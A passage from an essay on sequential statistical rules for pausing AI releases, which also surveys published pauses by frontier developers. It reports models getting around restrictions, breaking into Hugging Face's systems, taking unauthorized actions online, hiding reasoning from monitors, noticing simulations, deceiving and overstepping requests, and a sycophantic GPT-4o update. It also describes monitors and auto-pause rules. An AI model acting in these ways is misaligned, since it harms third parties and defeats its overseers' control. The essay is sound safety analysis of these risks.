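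The remedy is to split the initial unit among several bets. An average of fair bets is fair, so Ville's inequality still applies to the total. With a third of the unit on a 30% increase, a third on a doubling and a third on a fourfold increase, the boundary is 22 reports at the first look and 76 at the fifth. This is never more than two reports above the boundary for a single bet on a doubling. A team can also split the unit to cover several kinds of harm. If it divides the unit equally among 20 categories, each with 10 expected reports, a single bad category needs at most 25 reports at the first look instead of 20.

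Lindon and Kallus spread the money over every possible rate at once, using a bell-like family called the gamma distribution, centred on no change. A number φ sets how tightly the bets cluster around that centre. With φ at 1, the gambler's money is

M = c! × e^μ / (1 + μ)^(c+1).

They prove that the mixture eventually detects any lasting difference in the average rate. The table shows how much this breadth slows detection. Each figure is the amount of use before the money reaches 40, measured by the number of reports expected from a safe model over that much use. The figures assume that reports arrive at exactly their average rate.

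| True harm | Bet on exactly that harm | Gamma mixture | Bet on a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% more | 90 | 158 | Probably never |
| Twice as much | 9.6 | 15 | 9.6 |
| Four times as much | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

A team that uses the mixture waits roughly 55% to 75% longer than one that guessed the size of the harm correctly, but it avoids the risk of never detecting the harm. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for AI systems under attack. It shows that a mixture monitor that can shut a system down limits the total excess of harmful events to roughly the square root of the number of trials, whereas a monitor built for one fixed size of harm can let the excess grow in proportion to the number of trials.

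In the rollout, the mixture's thresholds are 23 reports at the first look and 77 at the fifth. The corresponding z-scores are 4.1 and 3.8, so the bar is almost flat. Setting φ to 50 concentrates the bets on very small changes and makes the bar higher early than late, with z-scores of 7.6 at the first look and 4.4 at the fifth, but it is still far above O'Brien–Fleming's at the end.

### Harm that begins after release

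All these bets start on the first day, which is a weakness if the harm starts later. If the new model performs exactly like the old one over the first four looks, with 40 reports in total, the gambler who bet on a doubling has about 0.000005 units left. If users then discover a jailbreak that doubles the rate of harm, the money must grow more than eight-million-fold to reach 40. That takes about four more batches of use, while a gambler who started fresh on the day of the jailbreak would need about one.

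CUSUM, a method from the 1950s, gives the gambler that fresh start without anyone having to know the day. After each batch, the team updates a running figure:

new figure = likelihood ratio for the latest batch × the larger of the old figure and 1.

The CUSUM starts each batch at 1 or higher, whatever the earlier losses, so old clean data don't dilute a new signal. Suppose the jailbreak brings 20 reports in the fifth batch, too few for the total to cross the O'Brien–Fleming boundary. The original bet is then at 0.0002, while the CUSUM is at 47.6, above its threshold of 40.

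*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends the method to data whose exact distribution is unknown. An e-process is a measure of evidence whose expected value, if the null hypothesis is true, is at most 1 no matter when one stops. The gambler's money is one example. An e-detector combines e-processes that start at successive times, either by taking the largest, as CUSUM does, or by adding them up. The sum reacts sooner at the same threshold. The paper applies an e-detector with a threshold of 1,000 to eight seasons of scores from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. It detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

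A threshold of 40 gives a weaker guarantee for an e-detector than for a fair bet. The fair bet has at most a 2.5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, while the e-detector will eventually raise one, and the guarantee is only that the average wait is at least 40 updates. That is eight rollouts if the team updates once per batch, but less than two days if it updates every hour. Shin and colleagues note that the threshold can be very conservative for CUSUM, so the actual average wait can be much longer.

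A team can keep the stronger guarantee by giving each possible starting time a share of the initial unit, but later starts then get very little. With shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, a jailbreak that starts in the fifth batch has to produce 25 reports in that batch to trigger the rule, instead of 20, and one that starts in the hundredth has to produce 34. A bar that guards against new harm forever, with a fixed lifetime allowance for false pauses, therefore has to become stricter as the release ages. The team can reserve larger shares for risky moments it can foresee, such as a new feature or a jump in users. For a model in long use, though, it seems better to accept an occasional false alarm and investigate it quickly.

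### Software that rolls itself back

Large internet companies already use sequential tests to halt releases. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes canary testing, in which a company gives a new software version to a tiny random group of users and returns to the old version if the new one does worse, such as by producing more errors.

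Netflix adopted anytime-valid tests because its developers kept repeating tests that were valid only once. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports two cases. In one, a change made films slower to start. The test compared the whole distribution of delays, since a few very long waits matter more to viewers than a small shift in the average. Its p-value fell below 0.01 after about 65 seconds. In the other, a bug stopped films from playing on some devices, and the test detected it in 11 seconds, where the earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. In both cases the system alerted developers, and in the first it kept the faulty version from general release.

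Netflix's tests also end when the data show with high confidence that any remaining difference is too small to matter, so developers get an answer in finite time without a fixed number of looks.

Spotify's platform can roll back a feature without a human decision. According to Spotify's *What is an Auto-Rollback?*, the platform continuously compares users who have a new feature with users who don't on guardrail metrics, which are measures that a change must not make worse. If a metric crosses its threshold, the platform cuts the feature's exposure to 0% within seconds. Spotify recommends this for crashes, errors and severe slowdowns, which are unambiguously bad, and leaves drops in engagement or revenue to human judgement.

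Spotify also suggests a stricter threshold for automatic action than for human review, such as a p-value of 0.01 for action and 0.05 for review. With the bet on a doubling, 19 reports at the first look would trigger an investigation and 22 would trigger an automatic pause. This is a sensible model for a release team because a reviewer can catch duplicate or mistaken reports that an automatic rule would count.

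Some companies still plan an end to monitoring. Uber uses an always-valid interval but monitors only until it reaches an expected sample size. Schultzberg and Ankargren, in *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, explain that Spotify's experiments use group sequential tests, the family that includes O'Brien–Fleming, because its data arrive in batches. They advise choosing a method partly by whether one can estimate the maximum sample size. One can do so for a two-week canary stage, though not for the release that follows it.

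Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, attributes this rollback rate to guardrails that every experiment must include. The figure also counts changes that merely failed to improve their target, so it does not measure how often new features do damage. But it shows that a company can withdraw nearly half its changes and carry on when each withdrawal is easy and the old version still works.

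Netflix's test is fast because its events arrive many times a second. At the rollout's initial pace, a safe model generates one report a day. The same kind of test then needs about ten days to detect a doubling of that rate, and no choice of boundary can reduce that to seconds.

### Anytime-valid tests of AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI, mostly to tests and single tasks. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let an auditor choose each test case based on earlier results. The auditor bets that the system's accuracy in some type of case is below a set standard. Because the auditor places each bet before seeing the next result, choosing cases where they suspect the system is weak doesn't inflate the false-alarm rate.

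They tried the method on a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human reviewers in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An auditor that hadn't been told the categories still learned to pick cases from the weak ones. The most powerful version of the test combined adaptive bets with change detection, since an auditor may need time to find the problem. In a separate experiment with science questions and artificial faults, an auditor that already knew where the fault was needed 15 to 25 cases to prove it.

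Passing a system is harder than failing it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully certify, before the auditor's search budget runs out, that the search will find nothing. Auditors who followed fixed plans also often passed faulty systems because they looked in the wrong places. So a targeted review of the first reports can justify pausing a release early, but an equally short review that finds nothing can't justify expanding it.

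*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) monitors an AI agent during a single task and stops it when it seems bound to fail. After each step, another model scores the agent's progress. E-valuator estimates how much more probable the scores so far are in failing runs than in successful ones. With a 30% limit on false alarms, it needed 5.5 steps on average to detect a failing run on a set of mathematics problems, while every rival method needed at least 6.8.

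They also tested thresholds using an estimated likelihood ratio. On a question-answering task with a false-alarm limit of 40%, a threshold based on Ville's inequality stopped 41% of the successful runs and 84% of the failing ones. E-valuator, which sets its threshold from past runs with known outcomes, stopped 31% of the successful runs and 78% of the failing ones.

An exact guarantee can require much more data than an approximate one. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) compared poker-playing agents using a correction for luck that cut the variance of the results by a median factor of 54. The correction reduced the number of hands needed by a factor of 74 with a guarantee that holds only approximately, in large samples, but by a factor of only 1.37 with an exact guarantee. In the paper's simulation of a leaderboard, stopping at the first favourable look at an ordinary confidence interval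 gave 61% false positives. A release team that counts independent reports can avoid choosing between exact and approximate guarantees by using the exact likelihood ratio. This helps because large-sample approximations are least reliable in the first days.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, ask how a developer can evaluate a stopping rule before using it. They studied gates that block an agent's action when a monitor scores it as too risky, then either end the task or let the agent try again. A log of 7,200 tasks run without a gate wasn't enough to determine whether either of two retry gates was acceptable, because it didn't show what the agent would do after a refusal. Rerunning only the blocked tasks from saved states led to the same decisions as live tests, with half the agent calls. For gates that end the task, the log can be enough if it records when each harm occurred.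 Without that timing, they couldn't tell whether a harm came before the gate would have stopped the task, so the highest harm rate they had to allow for was up to 2.5 times as large.

A developer could test several pausing rules on data from past releases in the same way. It would need the date of every report, and releases that ran long enough to show what an early pause would have prevented.

### Assumptions that a release breaks

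The guarantee against false pauses accounts only for repeated checks of the data. Behera and Payal say their monitor also assumes that outcomes are independent, that each group's rate of harm is stable, and that data is missing only for reasons unrelated to whether harm occurred. A real release is likely to violate all three assumptions.

Reports often cluster, because one news story or shared jailbreak can prompt many people to complain about the same thing. If every incident in the rollout produced two reports, a safe model would have a 3.2% chance of reaching 20 reports at the first look, instead of 0.35%. That look alone would exceed the 2.5% that the rule allows across all looks. The team should therefore count distinct incidents rather than reports.

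Rates also drift, but Lindon and colleagues assume that the pattern of time between events stays stable, which is doubtful for a test that lasts weeks rather than a minute. Lindon and Malek developed tests that compare groups while the underlying rates change. If half the users have each model and the two are equally harmful, each report is equally likely to come from either group, whatever else is happening that day. The team can then bet on which group the next report will come from. By direct calculation, detecting a doubling takes about 43 reports from users of the new model and 22 from users of the other, roughly twice the exposure needed with a known baseline.

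Without a control group, the gamma mixture is vulnerable to errors in the baseline, because it detects any lasting difference. If safe models produce 60 reports where the team expects 50, the mixture will eventually pause all of them. The bet on a doubling has at most about a 15% chance of ever pausing such a model, because an excess that small usually counts as evidence against a doubling. A team that distrusts its baseline should therefore bet only on harms clearly larger than the baseline error it suspects, and accept that it will miss smaller ones.

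E-valuator deals with uncertain likelihood ratios by setting the threshold from past cases. This is not feasible for whole releases, because holding false pauses to 2.5% would require at least 264 earlier releases already known to be safe, according to Sadhuka and colleagues' formula with their usual split of the error allowance.

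## What frontier developers have paused on so far

Developers have far fewer than 264 past releases from which to set a threshold, and they have disclosed only a handful of pauses. In the clearest public case, a company withdrew an update that people were already using. Most of the other pauses came earlier, during training, internal use or preparations for release.

### After public release

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's post of 2 May, the update had scored well before launch in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it launched the update on the basis of the favourable results.

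The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. OpenAI watched the feedback over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about a day. The post gave no count of complaints. OpenAI left the older version in place while it worked on a correction, so it never had to decide when to resume.

The good numbers should have counted for little as evidence against sycophancy. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model will probably please trial users at least as much as a well-behaved one. The testers' remarks were vague but directly relevant. If such testers express unease about four in five bad updates and one in five good ones, their unease has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises a 10% probability of harm to 31%. A 31% probability is ample reason to delay an update that could easily wait a week.

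OpenAI drew a similar lesson and, in effect, lowered its bar for the earliest evidence. It said it would in future block launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good.

Companies can also withdraw a single feature. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, about three weeks after introducing the feature, because users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures it had generated. The rest of Gemini remained available, and Google began restoring the feature about six months later.

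### During internal use and training

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause before the public had access. OpenAI had given some staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model often kept trying to get around restrictions where earlier models would have stopped. OpenAI's tests had not caught this behaviour, and the company stopped internal access.

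OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI reran a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. By 20 July 2026, limited access had been back for several weeks without a serious evasion of the safeguards.

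OpenAI has not said how many incidents it saw or how long the pause lasted. Even a few could be strong evidence, as with the six blood clots reported after vaccination. If earlier models would have produced 0.1 such incidents on average over the same amount of use, three incidents would have a p-value of about 0.00015. MaxSPRT with a minimum of three cases would signal at three incidents, but the first threshold of a five-look O'Brien–Fleming rule would require five. A company would probably gain little by waiting for two more.

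The new monitor can also pause a single session and ask the user to check what the model is doing. If the alarm is false, the user lets the work continue. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often. This approach is close to setting a low bar for early evidence, which makes sense here because a false pause takes up only a little of one user's time.

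A more serious incident followed in July, when OpenAI's models, during an internal test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI also paused because early evidence suggested that its coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

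OpenAI restarted its work in stages. In mid-August, it was still holding its largest planned training run until smaller runs produced what it called "more evidence of alignment". It also kept many other Astra and cybersecurity workloads paused until they met a new security standard, and gave priority to safety work. Research in other areas and work on customer products continued. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing needed to investigate the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million.

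Recognising a break-in at another company did not require a stopping boundary. Deciding how to respond to earlier warning signs was harder, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen such signs weeks beforehand. Amodei treats the break-in as a warning. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he argues that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He wants every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. One company's incident should raise the prior probability of harm at the others, at least where they train their models in similar ways.

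Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside firm had set up a test environment incorrectly. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet.

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most of the training had resumed by 1 September, but some high-risk parts were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring tools.

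All four incidents involved models that testers were deliberately running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so they are poor evidence of how often the public version would do the same. They more strongly suggest that something had gone wrong in training, and Anthropic aimed its pause at training.

### Before release

OpenAI's concern about Astra also led to more safeguards and delayed its release by weeks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that the company had paused parts of its work on the model but still intended to release it. OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, even though it had concluded by then that the model did reach the Critical level. This meant that, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According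 to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had added stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's full course of action, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff may use it.

One of OpenAI's tests closely resembles the comparison in the example rollout. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra was also better at controlling its written reasoning, which monitors read, and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The drop in flags could therefore be partly because Astra is harder to catch, although OpenAI's other tests also found it better aligned.

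On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. The published accounts of that week don't mention any pause of the released model in response.

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that Astra had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI did not publish the bar or how far the model fell short of it. The company said it would keep building on the same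 base model while it worked on these failings.

Here OpenAI acted on test results alone, before any customer could be harmed. That looks like a much lower bar than the one it applied to GPT-4o. But poor scores on alignment tests are firmer evidence than a few testers' unease, so the two decisions alone don't show how far the company's standard has moved.

Anthropic has also held models back. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Amodei has said the company kept Mythos from release for four months for safety reasons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a stronger model that Anthropic had no plans to release, but that its staff used heavily in August for coding and other work. Holding a model back protects customers and removes many opportunities for misuse, but it doesn't protect outsiders from what the model might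 do inside the company. For example, a research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed a broader pause, saying it had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the pause had already delayed some launches. The published accounts give neither a date for resuming releases nor a level of accuracy the classifiers must reach.

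Some headlines merged this pause with another decision Amodei announced the same day. Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next generation of models, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said Anthropic would use the extra six weeks to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. He also said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay is a precaution, so it is little guide to how much evidence of harm Anthropic would require before pausing a release.

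The benefit of such a delay may be small. Lifland estimates that postponing pretraining by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model somewhat underestimates the effect.

The commercial cost is also uncertain. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One morning's trading can't isolate the effect of the delay, especially since the essay announcing it also proposed ways to slow the whole industry. By contrast, after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

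### No stopping boundary on record

None of the published accounts of these pauses mentions a statistical stopping boundary, a planned number of looks at the data, an accepted rate of false pauses or a number of incidents that would have triggered a halt. The companies may have unpublished rules, but on the public record, people looked at the evidence and made a judgement.

The closest thing to a preset rule is one OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's monitoring tools are meant to alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the activity automatically if nobody can resolve the alert in that time. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes this rule and a similar Anthropic system, which blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

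OpenAI's rule makes a pause the default, so staff need a reason to continue. A single unresolved alert is enough to trigger a pause, on the first day as on the hundredth. The number of false pauses depends on how quickly people can check alerts. If the monitor raises 20 false alerts a day and staff resolve 95% of them in time, the rule causes about one false pause a day. A company can accept that for a single training task. For a public release, where verifying one report of serious harm may take a week, nearly every alert would end in a pause.

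Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety bars. The two views are compatible if a company publishes the bar in advance and leaves the length of the pause open.

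### The signals that nobody publishes

The published cases can't show how often developers ignore early warnings, or how often they would be right to. A company may announce a pause to explain a late product or to show that it is careful, but it has little reason to announce that it went ahead despite a tester's concern and nothing went wrong.

Suppose a company receives 100 weak warnings in a year, pauses on 5 and ignores 95. Three of the ignored warnings lead to visible harm, and the other 92 lead to no harm that anyone notices. Some of those 92 may also have been real, but nobody outside the company can tell. The public learns only of the 5 pauses and the 3 ignored warnings that led to harm, so ignoring a warning looks like a mistake every time.

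The testers' unease about GPT-4o and the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in both became public after something had gone wrong, so they show that early signals can be real but not what share of them are. These accounts also don't describe any pause that the company later judged unnecessary, although a low bar should produce some.

Slow disclosure adds to the problem. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, complains that OpenAI seemingly took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. To estimate the two error rates, outsiders would need a log of every serious warning, including those the company dismissed, with its date and outcome.

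### What the written rules require

Most written rules for frontier models depend on what a model can do. A company tests for a dangerous ability, and if the test is positive, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. Evidence of actual harm plays a smaller part.

| Rule | Main trigger | Type of trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Capability threshold | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
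| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons or greatly speeding up AI research | Capability threshold, with a wider judgement of risk | Stronger safeguards and published risk reports |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and loss of control | Capability threshold | Safeguards and a reviewed safety case before wide release |
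| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Systemic risk that the developer can't judge acceptable | Mainly capability, with other evidence of risk | Safeguards, or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model |
| California's frontier AI law (in force since January 2026) | A "critical safety incident" | Mainly observed harm | A report to the state, but no required pause |

OpenAI's framework has the clearest provision for stopping. If a model reaches the Critical level, the April 2025 version requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The August pauses on Astra fit that rule, although the break-in was also a reason for them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company planned to revise its rules after the incident.

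Anthropic originally promised in its policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, it replaced this with a narrower promise to delay development if it leads the field and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. Constantin notes that Anthropic said this autumn that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. This did not lead to a general halt, but Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model for research aimed at improving later ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the pause on launches among the company's voluntary measures.

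The EU Code comes closest to a rule for pausing a model after release. Developers that sign it agree to define levels of risk in advance, mainly in terms of a model's capabilities, and to proceed only while they judge the risk acceptable. If the risk becomes unacceptable, they must act, and the options include restricting the model, withdrawing it from the market and recalling it. They must also monitor their models after release and report serious incidents, so observed harm can change the assessment. But the Code doesn't specify how many incidents require a developer to act, and the developer is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

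California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. They also include one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody would probably count only if it involved this kind of deception.

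Neither of these approaches covers a doubling in the rate of an ordinary serious harm, as in the example rollout, so the team would have to write its own rule. The model may have the same capabilities as its predecessor and so cross no capability threshold, and each of the 17 reports may be too minor to meet California's definition.

### Who should decide

OpenAI argues from its experience with its long-horizon model that, because "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", developers should begin with limited, closely monitored use and be ready to pause. Anthropic's experience independently supports this. Its audits before release had not detected misalignment as severe as its cybersecurity incidents revealed, and it has since added tests for those behaviours.

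The argument works only if the first stage limits the harm. Restricted access to the long-horizon model gave OpenAI a chance to find problems before more people had it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test with no customers involved, yet it still harmed another company. Limiting the number of users doesn't limit what a single agent can reach, so a small first stage for such models also needs strong isolation. It also needs someone willing to stop when the monitoring finds a problem.

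Jackson objects that the developer should not be the one to decide. He thinks OpenAI was probably right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra and gives it credit, but he calls relying on any private company for such decisions "negligent and naive". A company earns more by having the best model on the market, and a rival can profit from its delay. Even if OpenAI keeps acting responsibly, companies that are behind have strong reasons to release whatever they have. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

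Amodei accepts part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he calls for mandatory outside testing and for independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. He would also let the government block a release that poses an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that guards against arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. He would still rather give the government that power than trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own products.

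The case for leaving the decision with developers is mostly practical, because they see the data first, know their systems and can act within minutes. Public authorities can also move quickly when they receive the reports themselves. US agencies recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six cases, without relying on the manufacturer to make that judgement.

A published stopping rule would narrow the disagreement. If a developer committed in advance to a baseline, a definition of a serious report and a threshold for each look at the data, an embedded evaluator could check whether the developer had followed them. The developer could still choose too high a baseline or too narrow a definition, so outsiders would need to review those choices before the release. Even if that review took weeks, it would not slow an emergency pause, because the developer could then pause on its own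 within the hour.

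## The example rollout under different rules, and a rule for resuming

Before committing to a stopping rule, a developer should know how often the rule would pause a safe model and how much harm a dangerous model would do before the rule paused it. We can calculate both for the example rollout, in which a safe model produces 10 reports of serious harm per batch of use and the team looks at the data after each of five batches.

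The O'Brien–Fleming thresholds used so far (25 reports at the first look, then 35, 45, 55 and 65) come from the bell-curve approximation and would pause nearly 3% of safe models. The table uses exact Poisson probabilities, which are standard for counts of rare independent events, and limits each rule to pausing at most 2.5% of safe models. The easy-early rule is the earlier 20-to-1 rule with its first threshold raised from 17 to 18, because a threshold of 17 at the first look would by itself exceed that limit.

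| Rule | Reports needed at the five looks | Safe models paused |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-early (O'Brien–Fleming) | 28, 37, 46, 56, 66 | 2.1% |
| Flat (Pocock) | 19, 33, 45, 57, 69 | 2.0% |
| Easy-early | 18, 32, 46, 61, 75 | 2.1% |

All three rules pause about the same share of safe models, but they differ in how they handle harmful ones. In the next table, extra reports are those beyond the number a safe model would have produced by the pause, or by the fifth look if there is no pause.

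| Rule | Doubled harm: paused at first look | Doubled harm: paused by second look | Doubled harm: extra reports | 30% more harm: never paused | 30% more harm: extra reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-early | 5% | 70% | 23 | 51% | 13.5 |
| Flat | 62% | 90% | 15 | 60% | 12.7 |
| Easy-early | 70% | 93% | 14 | 72% | 12.6 |

If the model is twice as harmful as its predecessor, every rule almost certainly pauses it by the fifth look. The hard-early rule usually needs a second batch, which leads to about eight more reports of serious harm than under the flat rule. The easy-early rule leads to only one fewer report than the flat rule.

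For a 30% increase, the hard-early rule misses the fewest harmful models, but it catches most of them at the last two looks, when little of the rollout remains, so it allows slightly more harm during the rollout than the other two rules. If monitoring stopped at the fifth look and the model stayed in use, the hard-early rule would have prevented more harm than the flat rule after about three further batches. This advantage matters less if the team keeps monitoring.

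These figures treat the baseline of 10 reports per batch as exact, but the team has to estimate it from the previous model. The software manual *Exact Sequential Analysis for Poisson and Binomial Data* (Silva and Kulldorff, 2026) cites simulations in which this uncertainty was negligible if the historical data contained at least five times as many events as the planned limit of monitoring. The limit here is 50 expected reports, so the team would want at least 250 reports from the old model. With fewer, it should use a test that allows for chance variation in both the old and new data.

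### From 1% of users to everyone

If the team looks after every 10 expected reports, expanding the release makes the batches arrive faster but doesn't change these results. But many teams would look at the end of each stage instead, which makes the later batches much larger.

Suppose the release spends ten days each at 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of users. A safe model would produce 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 reports in those stages, or 1,440 in all. For that total, an O'Brien–Fleming rule sets the ceiling at about 75 more reports than expected at every look. At the first look, the rule would pause the release only after about 85 reports, where a safe model would produce 10.

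The table gives approximate results for the three shapes, with thresholds recalculated to keep false pauses within 2.5%.

| Rule | Extra reports before a pause, doubled harm | Extra reports before a pause, 30% more harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-early | 140 | 135 |
| Flat | 25 | 55 |
| Easy-early | 20 | 55 |

When a model doubles the rate of reports, the rules rank in the same order as before, but the gap is far wider. The hard-early rule allowed 1.6 times as many extra reports as the easy-early rule with equal batches, and it allows seven times as many in this rollout because it almost never pauses the release before 10% of users have the model. The full release also supplies enough data for every rule to detect a 30% increase by the end, so the hard-early rule loses its main advantage from the first comparison.

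The easy-early rule does well here only because its later thresholds rise moderately. If the team kept the likelihood-ratio rule for detecting a doubling, its threshold would rise so much that it would miss most 30% increases and allow about 340 extra reports on average.

A team that prefers O'Brien–Fleming can avoid the worst of this by giving each stage its own share of the false-alarm allowance. With one look per stage and equal shares, the result is a flat rule.

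### Which rule has the lowest expected loss

The best choice also depends on how bad each of the two errors is. In the original rollout with equal batches, suppose a pause lasts until the end. Let r be the ratio L/C counted per batch, which is the net damage a doubled model does in one batch divided by the benefit users lose when a safe model is unavailable for one batch.

In 1,000 releases of safe models, false pauses cost users 15 batches of benefit under the hard-early rule, 49 under the flat rule and 76 under the easy-early rule. A doubled model does damage for 2.3, 1.5 and 1.4 batches on average. If the prior probability of a doubling is 1%, the expected loss per release is therefore

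- 0.01 × 2.3 × r + 0.99 × 0.015 under the hard-early rule
- 0.01 × 1.5 × r + 0.99 × 0.049 under the flat rule
- 0.01 × 1.4 × r + 0.99 × 0.076 under the easy-early rule.

The first is lowest when r is small, and the last is lowest when r is large. The table uses unrounded figures to show where the best rule changes.

| Prior probability of a doubling | Hard-early is best | Flat is best | Easy-early is best |
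|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | r below 0.4 | 0.4 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 1% | r below 4 | 4 to 25 | above 25 |
| 0.1% | r below 44 | 44 to 250 | above 250 |

With a prior of 1% and a harm 20 times as bad as the lost benefit, the flat rule performs best. Its first two thresholds, 19 and 33, are also those of the best rule for a final withdrawal at the same ratio of harm to lost benefit.

The hard-early rule's place in this table depends on the assumption that a late false pause loses less of the rollout than an early one, because less of the rollout remains. If every false pause lasts ten days instead, the hard-early rule loses as much of the rollout to false pauses as the other rules do, and it lets a model that doubles the rate of harm run for longer. For large harms, the case for the rule therefore depends on pauses being long.

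### Twenty harms at once

A real release team watches more than one kind of harm. If it tracks 20 independent categories and allows a 2.5% chance of a false pause in each, it would wrongly pause about 40% of safe models (1 − 0.975²⁰).

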